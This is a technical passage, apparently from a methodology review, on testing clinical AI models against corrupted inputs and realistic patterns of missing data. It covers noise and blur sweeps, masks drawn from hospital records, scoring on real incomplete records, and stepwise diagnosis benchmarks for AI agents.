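The X-ray and laboratory rows are both flat, for different reasons. Both models need the X-ray, since AUROC falls by about 0.07 without it, but blurring it hardly affects them. Doctors judge an enlarged heart largely by its width relative to the chest, and a 13-pixel blur on an image 320 pixels wide leaves the outlines of the heart and chest visible. The same blur could hide a small nodule, so the result applies only to this task.

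Deleting the laboratory values did not lower AUROC for either model, so their flat curves do not show that the models withstand wrong results. The severe level is also less severe than it looks, because it replaces all 50 values with random numbers but keeps the 50 indicators of which tests are missing. The model's input therefore still shows which tests the doctors ordered. To measure how much the model depends on the values and how much on the ordering pattern, an evaluator should scramble the values, the indicators and both, in three separate runs.

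The ECG rows show how a damaged input can mislead a model. With severe noise, Flex-MoE did slightly worse than with no ECG, although the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Palo and colleagues' model gives each input a learned weight, which should fall when the input is poor. In the one trained copy that they inspected, the laboratory weight fell from 0.37 on clean values to 0.11 on random ones. The ECG weight fell from 0.45 on clean ECGs to 0.36 at moderate noise, but rose to 0.51 at severe noise, higher than for clean ECGs.

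In their second task, predicting death within 48 hours, Palo and colleagues used inputs that other networks had already turned into vectors. They set 10%, 30% or 50% of the numbers in a vector to zero and added noise. This doesn't resemble any hospital fault, because a bad X-ray would pass through the image network first and could come out as an ordinary-looking vector. The ranking of their model and Flex-MoE also differed between tests. With inputs deleted, their model scored 0.798 against 0.783 for Flex-MoE and was ahead in all five training runs. With damaged inputs, Flex-MoE scored 0.859 against 0.856 for their model, a difference too small to show which is better.

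### Which hospital faults the operators resemble

Adding noise to an input imitates electrical interference, poor electrode contact or an underexposed image. For ECGs, recordings of real faults exist. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) adds recorded muscle noise, baseline wander and electrode motion to clean ECGs, which is more realistic than adding random noise. However, its 4,000 main test windows come from only eight records, so a confidence interval for the score should be computed by resampling records, not windows.

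Blur only roughly imitates patient movement. An MRI scanner, for instance, collects data over minutes, and a movement partway through produces repeated "ghost" images. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, imitate these ghosts but note that their operator does not fully simulate patient motion. A sweep of blur and noise leaves out other changes entirely. For example, staff usually X-ray unstable patients in bed with a portable machine, from the front, which makes the heart look larger. For a model that detects enlarged hearts, this probably matters more than blur.

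*TRACE* (2026) simulates detached leads by setting two of the twelve ECG leads, chosen at random, to zero. Real detachment is more structured. A loose left-arm electrode disturbs 11 of the 12 leads, because the machine uses it to calculate them, while a loose chest electrode disturbs only one. In 15 of the 66 pairs that *TRACE* could zero (23%), both leads are chest leads. The other 77% include at least one limb lead and leave ten leads intact, a pattern no loose electrode produces. *LVCG* (2026) simulates misplaced electrodes by changing the angles from which the leads view the heart. Its model tolerated moderate changes, but according to the paper, nobody has yet confirmed this in patients with documented misplacement.

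The results also depend on where in the pipeline the evaluator damages the input. *TRACE* adds a slow drift, like that caused by breathing, after the stage that would normally filter it out, so its score describes the network without the filter. To test the whole system, the evaluator should damage the raw input and then run the hospital's own preprocessing.

Palo and colleagues have no operator for several common faults in records, but an evaluator can write one for each.

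| Fault | What reaches the model | How to imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | A glucose of 5.5 mmol/L read as 5.5 mg/dL, instead of 99 | Multiply or divide one test by its conversion factor, before any rescaling |
| Stale value copied forward | A plausible result from an earlier day | Substitute the patient's previous result and give it the current time |
| Mislabelled sample | Another patient's results, consistent with each other | Swap the whole panel between two patients |
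| Note copied from an earlier day | Fluent text that is out of date | Substitute the previous day's note |

These faults are harder to detect than noise because each value or sentence looks normal. Existing text operators mostly imitate typing errors. In *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025), deleting, adding, swapping or replacing characters each lowered a medical model's accuracy by about five points, and inserting unrelated sentences lowered it by six. None of these operators produces a believable but outdated note. Gaps within a recording, like the blanked blocks in MuteBench, fall between damage and deletion because part of the signal is correct and part is absent.

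### Whether synthetic damage predicts natural change

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. They argued that a comparison of robustness should first allow for ordinary accuracy, and they defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β predicts the second from the first, using models with no special robustness training. A positive ρ means that the model copes with the change better than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. Effective robustness to synthetic damage correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. That is understandable,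 since the new photographs are not noisy or blurred. It is still a warning against using a sweep to predict how a model will do on another hospital's patients.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion for models that label street scenes. Average performance under synthetic corruption correlated at 0.76 with performance in real bad weather and at night. But they did not control for accuracy on undamaged images, so part of the correlation probably reflects some models being better in all conditions. Correlations for individual operators varied widely. Synthetic snow correlated at 0.87 with real snow, but synthetic fog correlated at only 0.35 with real fog. Synthetic frost predicted real fog better (0.68) than synthetic fog did, so an operator's name does not reliably indicate which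 real condition it imitates.

The medical evidence is similarly mixed. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models that answer questions about medical images and reported that the simulated damage was in line with the damage in real clinical images. That makes the test more realistic, but a model's score on simulated damage may still differ from its score on real damage.

Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction* that simulated motion exaggerates how well correction methods perform but can still help to compare them. They asked volunteers to move their heads during brain scans, then simulated motion of similar severity on other scans. They ran the same correction software on eight scans of each kind, and one person compared all 64 pairs without knowing which scan was which. The scan with real motion kept clearly more artefacts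 in 75% of the pairs, and the remaining pairs were about equal. In *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss* (2026), a network trained on real motion restored scans from two hospitals better than a copy trained on simulated motion.

Changes between sites need a separate test from the sweep. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) ran both kinds of test on models that read tissue slides. Their sweep covered noise, blur and staining. For the second test, they grouped similar images and held out whole groups, so that the test images differed from the training images. Average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.23 in this test, depending on the dataset. They state that the sweep does not reflect differences in scanners, staining or patients between hospitals. The second test only approximates these differences, so results from other hospitals would be stronger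 evidence.

An evaluator can check a corruption operator directly when a dataset contains both real and simulated damage to the same input. *CheXphoto* (2020) provides photographs of chest X-rays alongside software imitations of such photographs. If a model makes similar errors on both versions, the operator is a fair substitute for the real fault.

### Choosing severity from measured faults

Many studies choose severity by eye. Mielcarz and colleagues picked levels from subtle to pronounced that kept the anatomy recognisable, and they warn against reading the levels as clinical grades. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, adjusted each operator until the damaged image reached a set similarity to the original, from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. This makes the levels consistent across operators, but the score measures pixel similarity rather than clinical harm.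 Shifting a whole image slightly can lower the score a lot, while erasing a small lesion barely changes it. Liu and colleagues had three radiologists mark, for each operator, the point up to which diagnostic features stayed intact and the point at which diagnosis became difficult but still possible. These thresholds reflect what an expert can see, but not how often such images occur.

For signals, the evaluator can measure severity in decibels:

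SNR = 20 log₁₀(signal amplitude / noise amplitude).

*Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) uses a published average of about 10 dB for muscle noise in ECGs from monitors worn at home or at work, so the noise is about 0.32 times as large as the signal. It applies the same 10 dB to baseline drift and mains interference, for which it had no measurements. *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* (2026) bases the size of its baseline drift on real recordings and the frequency on normal breathing rates.

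The same formula can be used to compare other sweeps. The random noise in *TRACE* has a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the signal, or 14 dB, which is milder than the average muscle noise above. Its drift is at 3 dB. Palo and colleagues set their ECG noise levels relative to a fixed range, so the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the signal. Because an ECG is mostly flat with sharp peaks, its standard deviation can be small relative to that range. If it were 0.1 on their scale, mild noise would be at 6 dB, and severe noise would be at −9.5 dB, with three times the standard deviation of the signal.

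An evaluator can set the corruption levels by measuring the noise in a few hundred consecutive inputs from the hospital's live feed and using, say, the median, 90th and 99th percentiles. Archived inputs are a poor substitute because staff often repeat a spoiled scan and keep only the good one. The evaluator can then weight the error rate at each level by how often that level occurs. Suppose that 80% of ECGs are clean, 15% have mild noise, 4% moderate and 1% severe, and that the model's error rates are 10%, 11%, 16% and 34%. The weighted error rate is 10.6%, while a plain average over the three noisy levels is 20.3%.

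Automatic quality checkers can speed up the measurement, but they may mistake signs of disease for damage. The checker in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) rated 98.2% of recordings from people with a normal rhythm as clean, compared with 76.9% of those from a database of abnormal rhythms, and it tended to fail on unusual beat shapes. A person should check a sample, especially from the sickest patients. Restless or very ill patients may also have more damaged recordings, so the evaluator should measure both the damage and the model's errors separately for each patient group.

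### Uses of an unrealistic sweep

A sweep can show when the hospital should discard an input. If the evaluator plots AUROC against the ECG's noise level and adds a horizontal line for the score without the ECG, the noise level where the curve crosses the line is a possible cut-off for ignoring the signal. In the table above, Flex-MoE's AUROC falls below its score without the ECG somewhere between moderate and severe noise.

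A corruption sweep can also show whether the model becomes less certain as its inputs get worse. Liu and colleagues asked each model the same question several times and measured confidence by how consistently it answered. As image quality fell, accuracy dropped but confidence stayed high. A hospital that uses low confidence to decide which cases a doctor reviews would miss many of these errors, whether or not the simulated damage resembles the damage in its own scans.

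A sweep can reveal fragile models that do well on clean data. In the tests of Cui and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on damaged ones. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about six points. Of the 15 operators that did the most harm to models that outline organs and lesions, nine imitated faults specific to medical imaging, so a sweep designed for ordinary photographs would have missed them.

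Results should be reported for each severity level, because *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of models can change with severity and that a single average hides this. *VLM-RobustBench* also reports the largest drop at the lowest severity. A large drop at that level deserves investigation even if the corruption operator is crude, since a doctor would hardly notice such mild damage.

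## Building tests that imitate real patterns of missing data

A random-drop test hides inputs from patients picked by chance. An evaluator who has audited the target hospital can instead hide them from the kinds of patients who lack them there. In the notation of the two earlier formulas, the score of such a test is

T = E_test[ Σᵣ q(r | z) ℓ(r, z) ],

where q(r | z) is the chance that the evaluator gives pattern r to a patient like z. Random deletion sets q to wₚ(r) for everyone. If q equals the hospital's own π(r | z) and the test patients have the hospital's case mix, T equals the hospital's loss H. The methods below are different ways of choosing q, and the later ones need to know more about the hospital.

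Synthetic masks are useful when the hospital can share its masks but not its images or outcomes, or when a pattern is too rare in real records to score the model on it. They also let testers compare the model's performance on the same patient with and without an input. The next section covers running the model on the hospital's real incomplete records, which may seem simpler.

### Blocks, panels and time windows

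A panel mask uses one random draw to hide a whole group of tests that the hospital orders together. A time-window mask hides a stretch of the recording, and a block mask hides several measurements over the same stretch. The evaluator takes the groups and their missing rates from the audit, and samples the length of each gap from the lengths of real gaps.

Suppose that a record holds hourly values of ten measurements for a day, or 240 values, and the evaluator hides 24 of them. If the hidden values are scattered at random, the readings an hour before and an hour after a hidden value are both present about 81% of the time, so the gap is easy to fill. If the evaluator instead hides four of the measurements for six hours in a row, a model that runs at the end of the gap has no reading of those four from the past six hours.

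Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Deep is your Guess?*, reviewed deep-learning models that fill gaps in patients' time series. The developers had tested these models with scattered random gaps, even the models they had designed for non-random gaps. Qian and colleagues then compared eight of the models on PhysioNet 2012, the intensive care data that MuteBench calls Challenge-2012. The data cover 35 measurements over 48 hours, and 79.3% of the values were already missing. They hid a further 10% as single points, sequences in time or blocks, and measured the mean absolute error of the filled-in values. Filling every gap with the average gives an error of about 0.7.

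| Model | Lowest error across the three mask types | Highest error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDI | 0.25 | 0.28 | 12% |
| SAITS | 0.24 | 0.31 | 29% |
| BRITS | 0.297 | 0.32 | 8% |
| US-GAN | 0.31 | 0.37 | 19% |
| TimesNet | 0.33 | 0.36 | 9% |
| GRU-D | 0.45 | 0.65 | 44% |
| GP-VAE | 0.445 | 0.65 | 46% |
| MRNN | 0.708 | 0.90 | 27% |

Block masks were the hardest. GRU-D and GP-VAE degraded most in relative terms, and MRNN, already the worst, degraded by a similar absolute amount. GRU-D assumes that old readings lose relevance at a fixed rate and does not model how measurements relate to each other, so it has little information to use when a whole stretch is empty. BRITS uses readings from both directions in time and from other measurements, and its error hardly rose. The order of the models barely changed, so a test with scattered gaps would have identified nearly the same best models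 here but understated how badly the weak ones fail.

These figures measure errors in the filled-in values, and a model that fills in values less accurately may still predict death equally well. SAITS had an error of 0.206 when the researchers drew new masks for each batch of training data and 0.274 when they fixed the masks before training, a difference about as large as the effect of the mask type. An evaluator who compares mask types should therefore keep everything else the same. A simple baseline is also useful, since carrying the last value forward gave an error of about 0.41 and beat GRU-D in every version of that comparison.

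Losing a whole source of data can do more damage than losing a stretch of time. Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition*, hid 30% of the input from models that recognise activities from body-worn sensors. A transformer's average F1 across activities was 85.5 on complete data, 84.0 with scattered gaps and 83.4 with gaps in time. It fell to 79.9 when whole sensor units were missing, 78.1 when one type of sensor was missing at some body positions, and 77.2 when single measurement axes were missing throughout. The test recordings came from only two people, and body-worn sensors differ from hospital tests, so the sizes of these falls may not carry over to clinical AI.

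These masks don't depend on the patient, so in the scheme of Jackson and colleagues they are structured but still MCAR. They can reproduce which inputs go missing together, but the covariance between a patient's chance of missing data and the model's loss remains zero.

### Masks copied from real patients

An evaluator can bring the patient in without any model of why data are missing, by borrowing real masks:

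1. List the patients for whom the target hospital would have run the model, with each patient's mask at the moment of prediction.
2. For each of them, find test patients who have every input and who match on facts that the hospital records for everyone, such as age band, triage category, arrival by ambulance and time of day.
3. Pick one match at random, give that person the hospital patient's mask and score the model.
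4. Repeat with other matches and average over the hospital's list.

For example, the hospital's list may include a 79-year-old who came by ambulance at 02:00 and had an ECG and blood tests but no note or CT, which gives the mask (1, 1, 0, 0). A 76-year-old test patient who also came by ambulance at night has all four inputs, so the evaluator hides that patient's note and CT. Copying the whole mask ensures that inputs that go missing together in the hospital also go missing together in the test. Because the list comes from the hospital, the test also has the hospital's mix of the matched characteristics. Matching on severity would give the correct error rates, 6.8% and 11.2%, for the two example hospitals that each lack half of their CT scans.

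Some test patients already have missing inputs. Fan and colleagues multiply the patient's own mask by the copied one, so an input is present only if it is present in both. No other rule is possible, because a value that was never recorded can't be restored, but this one produces too many gaps. If an input is missing for 20% of test patients and, independently, in 20% of the copied masks, it will be missing in 36% of the test records.

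Matching also quickly leaves too few patients in each group. Five age bands, five triage categories, two modes of arrival and three shifts make 150 groups, so 1,500 complete records leave an average of ten per group and probably none in some. The evaluator then has to merge groups, which weakens the link between the patient and the mask. Even a perfect match covers only recorded facts. For example, the 79-year-old may have had no CT because she looked well, while her match may have had one because he looked unwell.

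### Probabilities set by patient group

When the hospital can supply only summary figures, the evaluator can divide patients into groups and give each group its own chance of missing each input. Zhu and colleagues did this for MIMIC-IV, but used their own figures instead of a hospital's. They first counted the patterns of missing data that occur naturally across six kinds of data, including laboratory values and notes. Of the 64 possible patterns, 47 occurred in their mortality task and 54 in their readmission task.

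For the simulation, Zhu and colleagues grouped patients by age and by SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, and counted a score of 5 or more as high severity. The template gives the chance that each kind of data is missing.

| Patient group | Medications | Laboratory values | Notes | Vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, low severity | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Under 40, high severity | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
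| 40–65, low severity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 40–65, high severity | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Over 65, low severity | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Over 65, high severity | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The template alone gives an overall missing rate of 8.7%. To reach a higher rate, they multiplied every entry by the same factor α and capped the result at 1:

p_final = min(α × p_template, 1).

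They then compared two models, GRAPE and MUSE, with and without an added method for reducing bias. All of them did worse with the template's gaps than with completely random gaps at the same overall rate. At a rate of 30%, GRAPE and MUSE lost the most accuracy among patients under 40, whose data the template hides most often. Any model would be expected to lose more accuracy when more data is missing, so this result doesn't show whether gaps in young patients' data are harder to handle than gaps in other patients' data. Comparing age groups at equal missing rates would test that.

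Multiplying the probabilities by α also changes the pattern as the rate rises. Reaching an overall rate of 50% requires an α of at least 5.7, which removes the vital signs of every patient aged 65 or under. No intensive care unit has records like that. Multiplying the odds instead avoids the problem. For example, multiplying the odds by 4.5 raises a 0.10 chance of missing data to 0.33 and a 0.35 chance to 0.71, so the groups stay in the same order and none loses an input entirely.

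Zhu and colleagues call their gaps MNAR, but whether that label fits depends on the model's inputs. If the model always receives the SOFA score and age, the gaps are MAR. If it does not, the MNAR label is more reasonable, because the SOFA score is calculated from laboratory values and vital signs that the mask may hide.

The direction of the template, meaning which patients lose more data, matters more than its exact numbers. This one removes more data from younger and less ill patients, as at the hospital that scans its sickest patients first. But Zhu and colleagues mention a dementia study in which brain scans are often missing for patients with advanced disease. An evaluator without audit figures should therefore run the template in both directions.

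Standard software can generate such masks. *MVIAnalyzer* (Restat, Tejkl and Störl, 2025) used the pyampute package to build 60 test cases by combining four patterns of missing data, Rubin's three mechanisms and five missing rates from 10% to 90%. In one of the patterns, called monotone, a patient who lacks one input also lacks all the later ones, as when a patient leaves a study. A grid like this is convenient for finding software faults, but many of its combinations will not match the missing data at any hospital.

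### Whether the mechanism or the amount matters more

The 2025 comparison by Digitale and colleagues is the most direct test of this question. They removed values from their complete synthetic intensive care dataset under five mechanisms: MCAR, MAR, and weak, moderate and strong versions of MNAR. In the strong version, what was missing depended only on values that were themselves removed. They removed an average of 9.6%, 18.1% or 35.9% of values, and made 20 datasets for each of the 15 combinations of mechanism and amount. The models predicted whether doctors would successfully take a child off a ventilator and, separately, the child's blood pressure four hours later.

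The amount of missing data affected accuracy more than the mechanism did, for both outcomes. Performance under MNAR was close to that under MCAR and MAR. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, but the two studies removed different data. Digitale and colleagues removed values from four-hour windows, and each prediction could also use the two previous windows, so a hidden value usually had a close substitute. Zhu and colleagues removed all of a patient's laboratory values or notes at once.

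Digitale and colleagues also split each incomplete dataset into training and test patients, so the mechanism was the same in both. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a model that a developer trains under one mechanism and a hospital uses under another. The amounts of missing data differed almost fourfold, which made an effect of the amount easier to detect. When staff measure an input every few hours and the model was built on similar data, matching the real missing rate is probably the priority. For scans and other one-off inputs, the evaluator also needs to know which patients lack them.

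### Written workflow rules

A clinician can often state the reason for a gap in the record as a rule, such as "no CT unless the X-ray was abnormal". The evaluator lists these rules in the order staff apply them, turns each into a condition on the record, and hides the data it excludes. The order matters because if an earlier step hides the X-ray, the evaluator must also hide the CT that depended on it.

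Suppose that 1,000 test patients all have both images and that 300 of the X-rays are abnormal. A strict rule that hides the CT whenever the X-ray is normal hides 700 CTs. But an audit of the hospital finds that 85% of patients with an abnormal X-ray have a CT, as do 8% of those with a normal one, often because of some other symptom. Hiding CTs to match these rates leaves 255 + 56 = 311, almost the same number as the strict rule, but 45 patients with abnormal X-rays now lack a CT. The model may well make its worst errors on those 45 patients, and the strict rule would test it on them only with both images.

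A strict rule is also easy for a model to learn. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Impute*, wrote rules that blank four fields in emergency department records. One rule blanks the critical outcome field if a patient in one of the two most urgent triage categories has low oxygen, fast breathing or a fast pulse. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict this field, with "blank" as a possible answer. AUROC was 0.986 when the training data kept the blanks and between 0.76 and 0.80 when other methods had filled them in. The triage readings that trigger the rule were among the inputs, so part of the high score probably came from learning the rule rather than predicting the outcome.

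If developers train a model on the rules that a robustness test uses to remove data, the model can infer a normal X-ray from a missing CT with more certainty than any hospital's data would justify. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using the hospital's real compliance rates and not sharing the test rules with developers.

The method also needs patients who had the test despite the rule. A hospital that strictly follows "no CT unless the X-ray was abnormal" has no CTs to hide for patients with normal X-rays. The test data must then come from somewhere that scans more widely, where the patients may be different.

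### Records cut off at the moment of prediction

An evaluator can hide everything that had not arrived when the model would have run, which requires no invented probabilities. For each patient, the evaluator sets a prediction time, keeps only the values filed by then, and recalculates anything derived from them, such as the highest heart rate so far.

| Input | Time it reached the record | Present at 09:00 | Present at 10:00 | Present at 11:00 |
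|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage note | 08:05 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ECG | 08:15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blood tests | 09:05 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CT report | 10:40 | No | No | Yes |

Here, one complete record yields three masks that all really occurred. The evaluator can plot the model's accuracy against time since arrival, which is often what a hospital most wants to know.

The cut-off must not depend on the outcome. For example, records should not be cut off 24 hours before death, because the time of death is unknown when a model is in use, and survivors have no such time. Digitale and colleagues used fixed times. They made the first prediction 12 hours after staff put the child on a ventilator, and set the outcome 12 hours after the prediction so that the record would not yet show that doctors had decided to remove the tube.

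Later data can still leak in when an evaluator fills gaps. To build their complete dataset, Digitale and colleagues drew a straight line between the last recorded value and the next one. If a patient's lactate is 2 at 08:00 and 6 at 16:00, this method gives 4 at noon, when a live model would have had only the 2. The filled-in value reveals that the patient is getting worse four hours before anyone measured it, so a test on such data can overstate the model's performance.

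Cutting off the record at a given time works only if the data include filing times, and it imitates delayed results better than refused procedures. The evaluation still leaves out patients who never had a CT unless the evaluator includes incomplete records.

### An input missing at a whole site

Some hospitals do not offer a particular test at all. To imitate this, the evaluator deletes the input from that test for every patient at one site, scores the model on that site alone, and repeats this for each site.

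If an evaluator deletes an input for every patient at some sites, a fixed model's average loss will be much the same as if the input had been deleted for the same number of patients at random, provided the sites have similar patients. It is more useful to compare the average predicted risk at each affected site with how often the outcome occurred there. Suppose a developer trains a model on three hospitals. At two of them, 12% of patients die. The third never measures a certain marker, and 4% of its patients die. The model can learn that a missing marker means low risk. At a new hospital that also lacks the marker but where 12% of patients die, it could predict an average risk of around 4%. A random-drop test may show that predictions fall when the marker is missing, but it averages over all the sites. Deleting the marker for everyone at one of the hospitals with 12% mortality shows how far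 the model would underestimate risk there.

This test has a small sample however many patients it includes, because three hospitals give only three results. Hospitals that lack a scanner may also be smaller than the ones whose scans the evaluator deletes, and may treat different patients.

### Stepwise disclosure for AI agents

Some AI systems choose which medical tests to order, so their missing data result from their own choices. Deleting inputs at random does not measure how well they choose. A stepwise evaluation starts the system with a short description of the patient and reveals each further finding only when the system requests it.

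Microsoft used a test of this kind, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026) describes Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, as simulating a panel of clinical experts that chooses the questions, examinations and tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The benchmark also scored the estimated cost of the tests, which matters because an agent could otherwise do well by ordering every test.

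These differences are large, and the task is closer to a doctor's work than answering a question with all the findings supplied. But doctors usually refer very hard cases to specialists, who were not in the comparison. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and Microsoft plans a hospital study. Journal cases also end in a confirmed diagnosis, so they cannot show how often an agent would order needless tests for a healthy patient.

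A hospital can build a smaller version from its own records. The evaluator decides what information the agent starts with, lists the tests it can order and releases each result only after the laboratory's usual turnaround time. Giving the same agent the full record in a separate run shows where its errors come from. If it is right for 90% of patients when given the full record and 83% when it orders its own tests, its choice of tests lowers accuracy by about seven points.

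The main difficulty arises when the agent orders a test that the patient never had. If the evaluator answers "not available", the agent can infer that the real doctors saw no need for the test. If the evaluator makes up a plausible result, it reflects the evaluator's idea of the patient rather than the real patient. The evaluator can instead report a range of accuracy that accounts for the missing results. Suppose the records can answer every request for 160 of 200 patients, and the agent is right about 128 of those 160. Its accuracy over all 200 is then between 64%, if it would have been wrong about the other 40, and 84%, if it would have been right about all of them. The range widens as the agent's choices differ more from those of the hospital's doctors.

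### Checking synthetic masks against real ones

Whichever method produced the masks, the evaluator can compare them with a sample of the hospital's real masks. The simplest check is the share of masks that would have to change for the two sets of pattern frequencies to match:

D = ½ Σᵣ |π(r) − q(r)|,

where π(r) is the share of real masks with pattern r and q(r) is the share of synthetic ones. In the cohort of Liang and colleagues, deleting the X-ray, the radiology report and the discharge summary independently, each at its real rate, gives D = 0.23. Nearly a quarter of the masks would be wrong even though every single missing rate is right. To find out how small D can reasonably be, the evaluator can calculate it for two halves of the real masks. If two halves of the same year differ by 0.03, a synthetic set at 0.04 is about as good as the data can confirm.

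D does not measure which patients have each mask. To check this, the evaluator can train a small classifier to tell real masks from synthetic ones, using the mask together with facts such as age, severity and time of arrival. An AUROC near 0.5 on new patients means the classifier cannot tell the two kinds of mask apart. The first example hospital, which scans its sicker patients, shows why the classifier needs the extra facts. If the evaluator hides half of the scans at random, D is zero, and a classifier that uses only the mask scores 0.50. One that also uses severity scores about 0.60, because patients with severe disease usually have a scan under the real masks, but only half of them do under the synthetic masks.

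It also helps to repeat the audit's small outcome model, whose only input is the mask, on the synthetic masks. If real masks predict death with an AUROC of 0.68 and synthetic masks with an AUROC of 0.52, the test has lost most of the predictive information in the pattern of missing data, and a model that relies on that information will score too low.

The evaluator should run these checks against masks that were not used to build the test, ideally from a later month. Otherwise, copied masks will pass because the check compares them with themselves.

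### What a good match leaves open

All of these checks use recorded facts, so two sets of masks can both pass and still produce different scores. The evaluator therefore has two kinds of assumption to vary openly.

The numbers an evaluator chooses for a missing-data template can change the reported error rate. In the example of 1,000 patients with half of the scans missing, the model's error rate is 6.2% plus 5.6 percentage points times s, where s is the chance that a patient with severe disease has no CT. An evaluator who picks s = 0.1 will report 6.8%, and one who picks s = 0.9 will report 11.2%, for the same model and the same patients. A plot of the error rate against s, with the hospital's audited value of s marked on it, is more informative than either number.

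The other concerns patients who never had the scan. An evaluator can hide a scan only from someone who had one, and patients who were scanned may be easier to diagnose without it than those whom staff could not scan. In the second example hospital, where 90% of severe patients go unscanned, the overall error rate is 4.0% plus 0.18 times the model's error rate on unscanned severe patients. The error rate on the most stable severe patients was 15% in the synthetic test, and using that figure gives an overall rate of 6.7%. If the hospital accepts an overall rate of at most 9%, the model stays within the limit until its error rate on unscanned severe patients reaches about 28%. Clinicians who treat these patients can then judge whether a rate that high is likely, which is easier than guessing the true figure.

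## Testing on records that are really incomplete

The most direct test is to run the model on each patient's record as it stood at the moment of prediction, with only its real gaps, and compare the predictions with what happened. This test includes patients who never had a scan, whom deletion tests leave out, and it keeps any information the gaps give about the patient. But the evaluator no longer controls which data each patient is missing, so the scores are harder to interpret.

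### Scoring by observed pattern

The mean loss over all patients directly estimates the hospital's loss H for the place and period the records come from. The evaluator should also report a table with one row for each missingness pattern, showing the number of patients, the number who had the outcome, the score and its bootstrap interval. Including the average predicted risk beside the observed outcome rate also helps, since a model can rank patients well within a pattern and still predict risks that are consistently too low.

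A row with few patients gives an imprecise score. Of the 678 trauma patients whom Catoire and colleagues studied, 424 had every predictor, 216 lacked one, 36 lacked two and 2 lacked three. If severe injuries were as common among the 36 as in the whole group, about eight of the 36 had one. An AUROC of 0.80 from eight severe patients and 28 others has a 95% interval from roughly 0.60 to 1.00. The evaluator can merge rare patterns, for example by the number of missing inputs, but should choose the rule for merging before seeing the scores.

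Overall scores can hide differences between missing-data patterns. In the same data, pattern submodels beat multiple imputation overall, mostly because they did better on complete records. Multiple imputation did better on the rare patterns, probably because each submodel had so few patients to train on. A hospital with more missing data than Bordeaux might therefore prefer multiple imputation.

Some metrics also change with the outcome rate, as Liang and colleagues warn for the area under the precision–recall curve. A model that ranks patients at random scores about 0.09 in a pattern where 8.7% of patients return to hospital and about 0.21 in one where 20.7% do, so comparing the two rows would make the second pattern look easier.

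How much an input appears to help also depends on which patients are included. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025), imaging contributed little across the full dataset and much more among patients with no missing modality. The full-dataset result reflects the hospital's actual mix of patients, including those who have no image and so can't benefit from one. The result for complete records is closer to the value of an image for a patient who has one, although patients with complete records also differ from the rest.

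### Harder patients or a lost input

A poor score on patients with one pattern of missing data can mean that the model needs the missing input, or that those patients' outcomes are harder to predict. The two example hospitals, which each lack CT scans for half of their 1,000 patients, show how different these two explanations can be.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, patients with a CT | 6.2% | 4.2% |
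| Error rate, patients without a CT | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| Difference | 1.2 points | 14.0 points |
| Part due to losing the CT | 3.1 points | 12.1 points |
| Part due to different patients | −1.9 points | 1.9 points |

In Hospital A, the model does 3.1 points worse on the unscanned patients than it would with their scans. Because those patients are mostly mild cases, the two rates are still so close that the CT seems hardly to matter. In Hospital B, the unscanned patients are harder cases, which widens the gap between the rates.

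To separate the two parts, the evaluator finds patients who had a CT and who resemble the unscanned ones in severity, age and other recorded facts. The model scores these patients twice, once with the CT and once with it deleted. The rise in the error rate is the effect of losing the CT for patients like these.

The same runs also test whether deleting a CT accurately imitates never having had one. If it does, the similar patients should have about the same error rate after deletion as the patients who were never scanned. If Hospital B scanned only its steadiest severe patients, as in the earlier example, the error rate is 9.2% for the similar patients after deletion and 18.2% for the unscanned patients. A difference like this means either that the unscanned patients differ in a way nobody recorded, or that missing CTs reach the model in a different form from deleted ones.

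In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) carried out the deletion half of this comparison. Their model uses heart ultrasound scans (echocardiograms) and ECGs to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. They trained it once on complete data, then withheld one input at a time from 245 test records. Withholding the ultrasound nearly doubled the average error.

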